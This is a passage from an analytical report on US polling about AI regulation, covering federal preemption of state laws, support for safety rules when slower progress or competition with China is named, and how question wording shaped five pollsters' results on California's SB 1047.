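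The result also helps explain the AI Policy Institute's 50%. If opinion was similar in both surveys, about half of the 66% who seemed willing to let state authority end would not have chosen a ceiling if a floor had also been an option.

### Polls by supporters of a national standard

TechNet, a technology industry group, commissioned Morning Consult to survey 2,065 registered voters in June 2025 and 1,978 in November 2025. Both surveys asked voters to choose, "even if neither is exactly right", between a single national development policy on AI and 50 states "mandating their own development policies". Each time, 71% preferred the national policy and 29% preferred separate state policies.

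Voters then answered a series of questions that mostly promoted national rules. When asked again at the end, they chose the national policy by 76% to 24% in June and 75% to 25% in November. In November, 76% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats chose it, according to TechNet's *New Poll* (2025).

The preference for federal leadership is probably real. Annenberg, which has no stake in the dispute and used a probability sample, found that 78% of people who took a side favored it. TechNet's arguments shifted its result by only 4 or 5 points, so most of the support was there before voters heard them.

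The size of the majority is less certain because TechNet offered no "unsure" option on this question. When it asked in November whether voters agreed that a single national standard was important, 19% had no opinion. If a similar share had been unsure about the choice between policies and the rest had split the same way, support for the national policy would have been about 57%.

The phrase "development policy" is also vague. It could mean safety rules for developers or, just as easily, subsidies and research funding. The state option was extreme, with all 50 states imposing their own policies. Neither option fit voters who wanted national rules plus a few state laws.

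Choosing a national policy also did not mean choosing to block state laws. In TechNet's November survey, 70% agreed that national standards would be crucial for compliance and could "still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents". At least 45% of voters must have both agreed with that statement and chosen the national policy at the end of the survey. Many of them may have had in mind something closer to a national minimum that states could exceed than a limit on what states could require.

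TechNet overstated its results at least as much as the opponents of preemption overstated theirs. It announced that 68% of voters thought state and local authorities should not set AI security standards, but the statement they agreed with was about "national security standards", which few people would expect local governments to write. TechNet also announced that Americans overwhelmingly preferred Congress to individual states as the leader on AI policy. The survey question offered Congress, the president or "someone else" and did not mention the states, and only 49% chose Congress.

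The Cicero Institute, a policy group that favors a federal approach, paid for a survey of 1,170 likely voters in February 2025. Its *Keeping America at the Forefront of AI Innovation* (2025) concludes that voters want "expert-driven" policy, not "patchwork state regulations". That contrast mixes whether experts should guide policy with which level of government should set it, since both states and Congress can consult experts or ignore them.

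### The case for uniform rules

Supporters of uniform rules mainly argue that complying with many different laws is expensive. A company that offers one model nationwide may have to follow every state's rules, and a startup has fewer lawyers than Google to work them out. TechNet's chief executive, Linda Moore, said that state legislatures had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, many of them overlapping or contradictory. In TechNet's November survey, 65% of voters agreed that 50 changing sets of laws would make it harder for smaller companies to develop AI.

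If a company can't easily build a different model for each state, the strictest large state may end up setting the rules for everyone, including people who can't vote there. The Senate Commerce Committee argued in 2025 that no single state should have that power.

TechNet tested two versions of this argument in November, each on about half the sample. Sixty-four percent agreed that "individual states" should not control AI development for the rest of the country, and 17% disagreed. When the statement named "large states like California or Texas" instead, 60% agreed and 23% disagreed. The rise in disagreement is probably not due to chance, though the drop in agreement could be. Naming example states seems to have made the argument slightly less persuasive.

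Many bills never become law, so the number introduced is a poor measure of the burden on companies. The Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption, reviewed state AI laws and concluded that they are not the "patchwork" the Trump administration describes.

Most supporters of federal rules would keep much of state law in place. The White House's framework would have Congress preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens. It would keep general laws on fraud, child safety and consumer protection, as well as state rules on government use of AI, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*.

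Opponents of preemption could cite Toscano and Stone's finding that 62% of voters thought states should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and at home. Someone could hold that view and also support the FRONTIER Act, which would still let states regulate AI's users.

### When the national standard is weak

Critics reply that a national standard can be weak. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warns in *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* that a weak federal law would work like a moratorium, since states could no longer pass strict rules. For example, a federal ceiling that required companies only to publish a short safety statement could override a state's testing law without replacing it.

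Many critics object more to overriding state laws before federal rules exist than to federal rules themselves. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that a well-designed federal framework may be the right goal but says that preempting all state regulation before Congress acts would leave a dangerous vacuum. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* similarly criticizes Trump's December 2025 executive order for targeting state laws now and leaving the federal framework for later. More than 250 state lawmakers have urged Congress to establish meaningful federal protections before overriding state laws, according to the *Fortune* commentary *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026).

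The polls support the critics on one point. TechNet didn't tell voters what the national policy would contain, and other surveys suggest that most would expect it to impose real duties on companies. In Tavern's poll, 86% wanted minimum safety standards, and 78% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents preferred mandatory guardrails to no regulation. A federal law with few requirements would therefore be quite different from what many of TechNet's 71% probably had in mind.

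### What a fair question would specify

Voters can't judge a federal standard without knowing what it would require, because it could be stricter than California's law or much weaker. They also need to know whether states could set stricter rules and what would happen to state laws already in force. Congress could override those laws, or leave them in place and only block new ones.

| Question | Content of the federal rules | Floor or ceiling | Existing state laws | Result |
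|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg: who should lead | No | No | No | Federal 52%, states 15% |
| AI Policy Institute: state authority | No | No | No | Until Congress acts 50%, own rules 20%, barred 16% |
| TechNet: one policy or 50 | No | No | No | One policy 71%, 50 policies 29% |
| Tavern: minimum or single standard | No | Yes | No | Floor 53%, ceiling 34% |
| Tavern: standard with transparency rules | Partly | Yes | No | States may add rules 56%, states blocked 31% |

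No published poll appears to specify all three. The Tech Oversight Project's district polls asked about existing state laws, but used the framing of federal preemption's opponents by describing them as laws that a member of Congress wanted to weaken.

In the last question of its survey, Tavern told voters that some people thought blocking state regulation would make sense alongside a federal standard with transparency requirements for major AI companies. Fifty-six percent still wanted states to be able to add their own rules, 31% said it would make sense to stop states from regulating AI, and 14% were unsure. Democrats favored letting states add rules by 64% to 22%, independents by 59% to 30%, and Republicans by 44% to 40%.

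Republicans had preferred the ceiling by 8 points one question earlier, so telling them something about the federal rules seems to have made preemption less attractive. The wording may explain this, because the earlier option only stopped states from going beyond the national standard, while this one would "prevent states from regulating AI". Chance may also have contributed, since with roughly 500 Republicans left in the survey, the margin of error on either lead was about 9 points.

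Transparency rules are also a modest offer in exchange for overriding state laws. Voters who want mandatory testing might accept a federal ceiling on state rules if the federal law required tests, or if it left California's and New York's existing laws in place, but no pollster seems to have asked them.

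## Support when slower progress and competition with China are named

Opponents of strict AI rules often argue that the rules would slow American companies and let China overtake them. President Trump gave this reason for rejecting a slowdown that even some leaders of AI companies had called for, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Several pollsters have mentioned slower progress or China in their questions, and most still found that about 80% of respondents favored rules or caution. In the main exception, 54% did, probably more because the question used the words "government oversight" than because it mentioned a drawback of regulation.

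### When a slowdown isn't a cost

The mildest way to name a drawback is to add a few words to a plain question. The Quinnipiac University Poll did this and found that 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slow AI development, while 9% were opposed. Among those who took a side, 91% were in favor. That is about the same as the 89% who supported outside review in a Verasight question that named no drawback and offered no "not sure" option. The measures differ, but there is no sign that mentioning slower development reduced support much.

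Warnings about slower progress may have had little effect because most people already want AI to slow down. In a Quinnipiac poll, 47% said American AI companies should slow the pace of development, and another 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

Other polls found similar views. In one, 64% of adults said AI is developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026). The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults for that poll between September 24 and 28. A year earlier, nearly three quarters of adults in a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey supported slow, heavily regulated development.

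A fairer test would look only at people who don't want a slowdown. In Quinnipiac's poll, that leaves 23% of respondents, some of whom had no opinion on the pace. Since 86% of all respondents supported the safety standards and 77% wanted a slowdown, at least 9% must have supported the standards without wanting a slowdown. Support within the 23% could therefore be anywhere from about 40% to 100%. Quinnipiac could narrow that range by publishing the answers to one question broken down by the other.

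### Choosing between rules and speed

In a 2025 survey, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project asked respondents to choose between maintaining rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing the rules. Vigers and Lall report that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

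Demand Progress asked a similar question in September 2025 and got a much closer result. Fifty-four percent of adults said it was more important to have "more government oversight, even if it means slower AI progress". Twenty-three percent preferred faster progress with less oversight, and another 23% were unsure.

| Poll | Option for rules or caution | Alternative | Result | For rules or caution, among those taking a side |
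|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if slower | Oppose them | 86%–9% | 91% |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Maintain safety and data security rules, even if slower | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80%–9% | 90% |
| Fox News (2026), May | Protect the public interest | Promote innovation | 80%–19% | 81% |
| Balara, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks | Rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80%–20% | About 80% |
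| Demand Progress, September 2025 | More government oversight, even if slower | Faster progress, even with less oversight | 54%–23% | 70% |

Wording explains the gap between the Gallup and Demand Progress results better than the basic format does, since both questions paired two options and attached a drawback to each. Gallup asked about maintaining rules on safety and data security, while Demand Progress asked about more government oversight. "Maintain" suggests that the rules already exist, and people tend to dislike losing what they have. Data security is also popular in its own right. Gallup's alternative was more extreme too, because developing AI "as quickly as possible" goes well beyond wanting faster progress.

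These differences, and perhaps some difference between the samples, add up to 26 points, or 20 points without the unsure respondents. Gallup's respondents faced a choice too, and 80% still supported regulation, so the fall from 86% in one poll to 54% in another probably doesn't mean that people abandon regulation when they face a real choice.

Still, Demand Progress' survey has evidence that some support is soft. Just before the oversight question, 76% of the same adults said companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. So at least 22% of all adults wanted proof of safety but did not choose more oversight when it meant slower progress. Many of them were probably unsure, and some may have wanted safety rules but disliked the idea of government oversight. The questions on danger and safety both came before the one on oversight, an order that should have raised support for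 it.

Most people who trust AI, and so have more to lose if it improves more slowly, also appear to have chosen the rules over speed in Gallup's survey. Only 31% of respondents trusted AI at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions. The share was 30% among those who chose the rules and 56% among those who chose speed. But since 80% of respondents chose the rules, people who both chose them and trusted AI made up about 24% of all adults, or about three quarters of those who trusted it.

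The Fox News poll from May 2026 asked 1,002 registered voters what regulation should prioritize, and they preferred protecting the public interest to promoting innovation by 61 points. Majorities of Democrats (83%), independents (82%) and Republicans (77%) chose protecting the public. The poll is a weaker test than these results suggest, because the published description mentions nothing that voters would have to give up, and many people would think a sensible law could do both.

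### Weighing arguments on both sides

A few words about slower development are much weaker than the case a company would make against a testing law. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation comes closer to such a case in its briefings on AI that makes decisions about people's lives. Experts from both sides check that the arguments are the strongest in use. Respondents rate each argument separately before saying whether they favor the proposal.

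In 2025, 59% to 69% of respondents found the arguments against testing and audits convincing. One was that "being so cautious will hurt innovation," and another was that private companies can respond to risks faster than the government. 77% to 84% found the arguments in favor convincing, such as the argument that it is better to prevent harm than to react after serious harm has occurred. Final support for each measure was close to 79%.

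These results are compatible because respondents judged the arguments and the policy in separate steps. A respondent can accept that caution will hurt innovation and still support the policy because they think fairer hiring is worth it.

Sixty-nine percent of respondents accepted the most successful objection and 79% favored testing, so at least 48% must have given both answers. Acquiescence bias may have inflated ratings for arguments on both sides, but it can't easily explain why the supporting arguments rated higher.

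The ratings also don't measure how large a loss people would accept. A respondent who agrees that caution hurts innovation might be thinking of a delay of two months or ten years. A company fighting a real bill would cite a specific delay, probably a long one, and the bill's supporters would cite a short one.

The program also asked the same respondents about a treaty to ban weapons that use AI to fire without human control. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including the argument that limits on the United States and its allies could give enemies an advantage. Seventy-four percent still wanted the United States to work for the treaty, including 75% of Republicans. Support had fallen from 81% in 2024, a larger drop than for any of the program's domestic AI proposals. The argument about rivals may have become more persuasive, although a treaty, unlike a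 domestic rule, would bind the rivals who signed it.

### Falling behind China

Polls on domestic rules have usually put the China argument into a single question. Balara reports that in December 2025, about eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to AI that would manage risks to the United States, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The careful option didn't include the possibility that China might win as a result, so voters could choose it without accepting that outcome.

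The polling firm Change Research asked about the tradeoff more directly in a survey of 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7, 2026. A majority wanted stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that more Republicans favored than opposed stricter rules under that condition. In the firm's March 2025 survey, a majority in each party preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive globally. Republican support may have fallen since then, or the mention of China may have lowered it in the newer survey.

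Democrats and Republicans differed even less in an older poll by the AI Policy Institute. In June 2024, 75% of each party preferred a "careful controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI, according to TIME. The careful approach included keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so voters who worry about China had a good reason to choose it.

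When the same poll asked what the United States should do with its lead, there was no longer a majority for one position. Fifty percent wanted to use the lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements. Twenty-three percent wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. The other 27% chose neither. The more popular policy was far more ambitious than a domestic testing law, since the United States would have to impose it on other countries.

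Only 12% of adults think the United States is more advanced than China in AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Thirty-six percent think China is more advanced, 18% think the two are about equal, and 33% aren't sure. Yet all these questions are written as if voters believe there is an American lead to lose. People who think China is ahead may see little point in weakening safety rules to protect an American lead, or they may think that catching up is urgent and that strict rules would make it harder. Change Research could separate these reactions by asking voters who they think is ahead before asking about rules.

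### How much people care about leading

Polls differ widely on how important Americans think it is to beat China. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 69% called staying ahead of China in AI important. AP-NORC asked adults at almost exactly the same time what the government should prioritize in its approach to AI. According to Fortune, about half rated promoting innovation extremely or very important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China.

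Most of that gap probably comes from which answers each figure counts. AP-NORC's figure leaves out people who called competition only somewhat important, while Quinnipiac's presumably includes them, as its 91% for establishing AI guardrails does. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 people, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and counting the 34% who said it was somewhat important raises the total to 77%.

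Comparisons within a poll are more reliable than comparisons between polls, and in both polls safety rated well above competition with China. Quinnipiac found 91% for guardrails and 69% for staying ahead of China. In AP-NORC's poll, about 80% rated keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, at least 30 points more than the share who said the same about competing with China. But AP-NORC's respondents rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them.

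A high rating for American leadership is poor evidence that the public opposes regulation. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of adults rated American leadership in AI at least 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37% gave it a 10. It concludes that the public appears to think winning the race should be a top national priority. But respondents rated leadership on its own, and in what seems to be the same survey, 78% gave monitoring and oversight of the most capable systems at least a 6.

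In Gallup's 2025 survey, 79% of respondents said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% preferred to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, so at least 59% must have given both answers. They may want the lead but consider safety more important, or they may doubt that safety rules would cause the country to lose it.

Some may also hope that other countries will accept similar rules. Fox News found voters almost evenly split in May 2026 on whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries (51%) or act independently (49%). Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, while six in ten Republicans favored acting independently. The China argument is presumably strongest among people who favor acting independently, who expect U.S. rules to hold back only the United States.

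### Why age matters when the question mentions China

Older Americans care much more than younger ones about the US leading in AI. In Pew's survey, 56% of adults aged 65 and over called this extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. The gap between Republicans (54%) and Democrats (34%) was smaller.

The age pattern differed between the two Fox News polls. When the alternative was promoting innovation, 88% of voters aged 65 and over chose protecting the public, compared with 66% of those under 30. In December, when the alternative was rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, younger voters were more likely than older voters to choose caution. Mentioning China may have reduced support for caution more among older voters, who are otherwise the strongest supporters of AI rules.

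The word "rapid" could also have contributed to the age difference. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 and over, so younger voters may dislike speed more. A pollster could test this by asking half the sample the December question and the other half the same question without the mention of China. If the China argument works mainly on older people, it threatens support in the age group that most favors testing laws.

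### Costs people would notice themselves

Slower progress and a weaker position against China are drawbacks for the country. None of the rules-or-speed questions above asked people to accept higher prices, higher taxes, or the loss of their own job or a tool they use. A testing law could raise the price of a chatbot subscription if developers passed on their costs, and a new federal agency would need money from Congress.

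The AP-NORC results suggest that opponents of regulation might persuade more people with an argument about the economy. Most adults rated growing the economy extremely or very important, while only about half rated innovation that highly. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give the economy a high rating. Pollsters have mostly tested arguments about slower innovation and competition with China, which are lower priorities for the public.

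Job losses are a harder argument to make against AI regulation because many people expect AI itself to eliminate jobs. About 80% of AP-NORC's respondents wanted the government to make protecting workers a high priority. People who fear losing their jobs to AI may see slower development as protection, so opponents would have to persuade them that strict rules would drive employers away. The California Chamber of Commerce made that argument in a one-sided poll on SB 1047, which found more opposition than support.

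Delaying the next version of a popular chatbot would be a real loss for about half of voters and almost none for the rest. In December 2025, 48% of voters used AI at least monthly, and those under 30 were three times as likely to do so as those 65 and over, according to Balara. A pollster asking about such a delay would need to report users and non-users separately, because combined results would hide the difference.

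Economists' standard method for measuring willingness to pay would suit these questions. A pollster could tell each respondent that a testing law would add a certain amount to the monthly price of AI services, chosen at random from, say, $1, $5, $10 and $20. If support were 75% at $1 and 50% at $10, the median person would be willing to pay about $10 a month. The poll would need to be large, because with 1,000 respondents only 250 would be given each price, and the margin of error for each would be about 8 points with the AI Policy Institute's design effect of 1.85.

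An experiment like Lundgren and Tallberg's, in which people chose between invented proposals, could put a dollar value on several features at once if it also varied the price. Lundgren and Tallberg found that putting safety ahead of innovation made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal. Suppose a similar experiment found that each extra $10 a month made people 6 points less likely to choose one. Putting safety first would then be worth about $20 a month to respondents (12 divided by 6, times $10). That estimate would probably be too high, because respondents wouldn't actually have to pay.

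## One California bill, five pollsters

SB 1047, a bill that the California legislature debated in 2024, is useful for studying how question wording affects poll results because groups on both sides paid for polls about it. Voter support for the bill was 28% in the California Chamber of Commerce's poll and 78% in a national poll for one of the bill's sponsors.

The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary critical of the bill's opponents, developers of these models would have had to write a safety plan with tests and safeguards against catastrophic misuse, take reasonable care in following it, and hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest models. In 2025 he signed the narrower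 SB 53, which built partly on the work of a group he had announced in his veto message, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

Legislators weakened SB 1047 in mid-August 2024, partway through the polling. The earlier version would have let the state attorney general sue a developer for negligent safety practices even if nobody had suffered harm. The final version allowed such a suit only if critical harm had occurred or was imminent. Legislators also replaced a planned state office, the Frontier Model Division, with a board that had a smaller role.

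### The polls side by side

Outside groups can formally sponsor bills in California, and two of SB 1047's sponsors paid for polls. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), and Economic Security Project Action commissioned YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) ran three polls alone, starting with its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* describes a fourth, which it ran with a critic of the bill. Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), written for the Chamber, reports a poll by his firm, Bold Decision.

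| Pollster | Dates in 2024 | Sample and margin | What respondents read | Support | Oppose | Support among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | May 18–22 | 800 likely California voters, ±3.5 | Duty to test and add safeguards; no case against | 77% | Not in the summary | – |
| AIPI | July 9 | 1,000 Californians, ±5.2 | Tests and liability; arguments for, then against | 59% | 20% | 75% |
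| AIPI | Aug. 4–5 | 1,000 California voters, ±4.9 | Full wording not in the announcement | 65% | 25% | 72% |
| Bold Decision, for the Chamber | Aug. 9–12 | 1,005 likely California voters, ±3.1 | New agency, fines on startups, companies leaving; no case for | 28% | 46% | 38% |
| AIPI | Later in August | California voters, ±4.2 | Same opening description as in July | 70% | Not in press coverage | – |
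| YouGov | Sept. 11–13 | 1,136 registered voters nationwide, ±3.1 | Nearly the same text as David Binder Research's | 78% | 12% | 87% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball | Sept. 13–14 | 1,018 likely California voters, ±3.5 | Duties, state board and lawsuits; arguments against, then for | 62% | 25% | 71% |

A fifth pollster, BSP Research, interviewed 902 people for the Latino Community Foundation's (2024) statewide survey of Latino voters. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reports that 75 percent supported SB 1047 but does not quote the question.

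Lovely (2024), in *Californians Want Controls on AI*, wrote that majorities for the bill rose over time. In AIPI's polls, support rose from 59% in July to 70% in late August, more than chance would normally produce. That rise may reflect people making up their minds more than changing them. Between July and early August, the unsure share fell from 22% to about 10%, opposition rose almost as much as support, and support among people who took a side stayed about the same.

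### What the Chamber told voters

The Chamber's respondents read three sentences about SB 1047 before giving an opinion. The first described a new state agency that would "determine how AI models can be developed". This was an exaggeration. The version of the bill then under debate did include a new state office, but it left developers to work out the details of their own safety plans.

The second sentence was mostly wrong. Voters read that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they did not implement "orders from state bureaucrats". The bill covered companies that spent over $100 million training one model, which are not small startups by any ordinary definition. Brookings called the claim that it applied directly to startups and small businesses potentially the most widespread misrepresentation of the bill. The sentence also misstated what could lead to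 a fine. The American Prospect, a magazine that obtained the full question, explained that the attorney general could sue when a model caused or imminently threatened harm and its developer had ignored its own safety plan or fallen short of industry best practices.

Denise Davis, a Chamber spokesperson, told the magazine that the question came directly from the bill's language and highlighted its financial penalties. Her explanation may justify the size of the fines in the question, but not telling voters that small startups would pay them.

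The third sentence was a prediction, attributed to "some", that companies would leave California and take jobs with them. Opponents did make this argument, so a fair poll could include it. But the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, so a company could not have avoided it by moving its head office to Texas. Researchers at leading AI companies told The American Prospect that they didn't believe companies would change their behavior to escape the bill.

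Respondents read nothing about safety tests or catastrophic harm, and no argument for the bill. In the previous question, they read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs. The Chamber then asked for their view "given everything you just read". State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called the survey a push poll about "a made-up bill no one is authoring". A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill was surprised that opposition reached only 46%.

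The Chamber's survey next asked which level of government was best placed to address AI policy, and voters preferred federal to state by 51% to 25%. In AIPI's joint poll five weeks later, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did not act, while 34% thought only the federal government should regulate AI. The two results are compatible, as in the national polls on federal and state leadership, because a voter can prefer federal policy and still want California to lead if Congress does not act.

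### What the sponsors' question left out

David Binder Research told voters that the bill would require companies developing the most powerful new systems to test them before release. If tests showed that a system could cause a catastrophe, such as shutting down the power grid, the company would have to add reasonable safeguards or "be held accountable" by the attorney general. This summarized the May version of the bill fairly accurately, although "held accountable" was a mild way of saying that the attorney general could sue.

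YouGov used almost the same text in September, adding that the legislature had passed the bill and that it could have national effects. The text's description of when the attorney general could sue was out of date by then. Under the amended bill, the attorney general could no longer sue over a failure to test or add safeguards unless critical harm had occurred or was imminent.

Both pollsters omitted the opponents' case. Critics worried most about open-source models, because a developer can't control what others do with a model that anyone can download and modify. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* argued against an earlier version of the bill that would have made developers certify a model's safety before testing it and foresee every harm any user might cause. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* described "harsh liabilities"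 for other people's misuse and quoted the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who warned that the bill would cripple academic research.

Some of these claims were disputed. Brookings pointed out that the bill originally required only "reasonable assurance" of safety, which its text distinguished from certainty, and that legislators later changed the standard to reasonable care. But a pollster can include a disputed argument as long as respondents know whose argument it is and also read the other side's.

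The 80% in Economic Security Project Action's headline comes from YouGov's second question, which let respondents answer only that Newsom should sign the bill or reject it. Fortune (2024) reported nearly 80% support, which better fits the 78% in the first question. From the first question to the second, the favorable share rose by 2 points and the unfavorable share by 8, so most unsure respondents apparently chose rejection when they had to pick. If they had split in the same proportions as the other respondents, 87% would have wanted Newsom to sign.

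AIPI had asked Californians almost the same question in July, with a "not sure" option. Fifty-two percent wanted Newsom to sign, 14% wanted a veto and 34% were unsure. Excluding the unsure, 79% wanted him to sign, nearly the same as YouGov's 80%. The match is partly luck, since the polls covered different populations two months apart, but the different answer options probably explain most of the 28-point gap between the published figures.

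### Did AIPI lead its respondents?

Lovely, who supported the bill, acknowledged that sympathetic groups had run or commissioned the favorable polls and that opponents dismissed them as biased. AIPI's July question gives the opponents some grounds for complaint. It described liability only for companies that had not taken "appropriate precautions" and whose models caused catastrophic harm, and few people would defend such companies. It left out the new state office and the power the bill then gave the attorney general to sue before any harm occurred. It also described opponents as accusing the bill's supporters of "fear mongering", which probably made the opponents seem less reasonable.

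In other ways, AIPI's question treated opponents well. It put their arguments last and included their warnings about red tape, companies leaving the state and harm to small developers. It also didn't mention the $100 million threshold, the obvious reply to the warning about small developers. The same strategist who criticized the Chamber's question said AIPI's "at least attempts to present balanced arguments".

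The complaint is stronger against AIPI's July questions on individual provisions, which mentioned no costs. For example, 74% supported and 5% opposed requiring safety measures to prevent "hazardous capabilities and risks to public safety". In early August, at least 80% supported each of four provisions that AIPI highlighted, but only 65% of the same voters supported the bill. Differences in sample or date can't explain that gap. Voters may have disliked other parts of the bill, or they may have found the provisions easier to support when they saw no counterargument.

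The least popular provision in July was the Frontier Model Division, which 53% supported and 13% opposed, with 34% unsure. The Chamber's mention of a new agency alone is therefore unlikely to have produced much of the 46% opposition in its poll. The mentions of startup fines and lost jobs probably contributed more, as did the lack of any stated reason for the bill.

AIPI's polls also suggest that few voters were judging the bill on its details. In early August, 69% wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, and only 17% preferred Anthropic's proposal to hold companies liable after a catastrophe. Legislators then moved the bill much of the way toward Anthropic's position, and AIPI's next poll found 70% support for the bill.

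### A question written with an opponent

AIPI wrote the questions for its September poll with Dean Ball, who opposed the bill and later became a White House adviser. AIPI called him an economist in its headline, but the biography in its announcement describes him as a policy researcher on AI and other emerging technologies at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, called the poll an adversarial collaboration, a term for research that people who disagree design together.

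Voters read the following, in this order, and then said whether they supported or opposed the bill:

- SB 1047, which the question also gave by its full title, would place new requirements on developers of large AI models, including safety protocols, audits and certification that they had complied.
- A new state board would regulate these models, and the attorney general could bring civil actions over violations.
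- Opponents argue that the bill could centralize power within the AI industry, particularly by harming open-source AI, which they consider essential for competition, innovation and research on making AI safer.
- Supporters argue that people may use future models for dangerous purposes, such as cyberattacks or developing biological weapons, and that California must make sure developers take safety precautions.

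Sixty-two percent supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Support was 68% among Democrats, 58% among independents and 53% among Republicans.

AIPI's announcement doesn't describe the negotiations, but comparing the question with earlier ones suggests what each side gave up. AIPI dropped the accusation of fear mongering and replaced its short, favorable summary with a list of burdens. Ball accepted the bioweapons argument, let the supporters' argument come last, and did without the claims about startup fines and departing companies that the Chamber had relied on. The description still made the bill sound tougher than it was. It used "regulate" for a board that would mainly update the bill's thresholds and issue guidance, and it implied that the attorney general would have a broader power to sue than the bill gave.

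Among people who took a side, 71% supported the bill, compared with 75% in AIPI's July poll and 72% in early August. So AIPI's own wording doesn't seem to have inflated support much compared with a critic's wording. But Ball may not have chosen the arguments most likely to persuade voters. A specialist who opposes a bill because of open-source AI will want that argument in the question, while a campaign against the bill would probably test lost jobs and higher prices first.

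Support also weakened as the survey went on. After more arguments from both sides, 54% agreed more with supporters and 28% with opponents. When voters then read who was on each side, the result was 48% to 33%, with 19% unsure. The lead had shrunk from 37 points to 15. AIPI put the first and most favorable result in its headline.

The names may have affected the answers. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, both Democrats, were among the opponents, while Elon Musk was among the supporters. Between the second and third questions, agreement with supporters fell from 61% to 50% among Democrats but was almost unchanged among Republicans (46% and 47%). But the third question also introduced new arguments about vague language and startups, so the drop can't be attributed to the names alone.

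Outside the poll, Ball also spoke favorably of parts of the bill. On a Lawfare podcast, he called transparency about safety plans "a good idea in general for the industry". After the veto, in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he suggested splitting the bill into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency. SB 53 later included whistleblower protection and transparency.

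### How much of the range is due to wording

The 50-point gap between the Chamber's 28% and YouGov's 78% reflects more than wording. YouGov interviewed registered voters nationwide a month after the Chamber's poll, and by then legislators had amended the bill and news coverage had grown. The Chamber also offered a "neutral" answer, which someone who understands a bill but has mixed feelings can choose, while "not sure" suggests not knowing enough.

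AIPI's early August poll is more comparable to the Chamber's. Both pollsters interviewed about 1,000 California voters online, four days apart, before the bill was amended. AIPI found 65% support, 37 points more than the Chamber, and the margin of error on that difference is about 6 points. The "neutral" option in the Chamber's poll can't explain the whole gap either, because support would have reached only 54% even if all 26% who chose "neutral" had backed the bill.

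Most of those 37 points therefore probably come from what voters read, including the earlier question about jobs and investment. The exact share is unknown because the firms recruited and weighted their samples differently, and the Chamber's poll covered only likely voters.

Small changes in what a poll asks can also affect the result. In AIPI's July poll, 59% of respondents supported the bill, but only 52% of the same people wanted Newsom to sign it and 47% wanted their state representatives to vote for it. The unsure share grew from 22% to 38% without a rise in opposition, perhaps because some people are more comfortable having an opinion than telling a politician what to do.

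### An experiment that would measure it

To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster would have to randomly assign respondents in one sample to different versions of the question, asked at the same time, with the same answer options and the same preceding questions. For SB 1047, every version could begin with the same short description of the bill. The pollster would then randomly include or omit each of three statements: that terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons, that small startups could face large fines, and that companies might leave California.

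This makes eight versions (2 × 2 × 2). With 4,000 respondents, only 500 would see each version, but about 2,000 would see any given statement and 2,000 would not. The margin of error for the average effect of one statement would be

margin = 1.96 × √( deff × 0.25 × (1/2,000 + 1/2,000) )

or about 4 points with a design effect of 1.85. If support were 60% among people who did not read about startup fines and 45% among those who did, the statement would have lowered support by 15 points, give or take 4.

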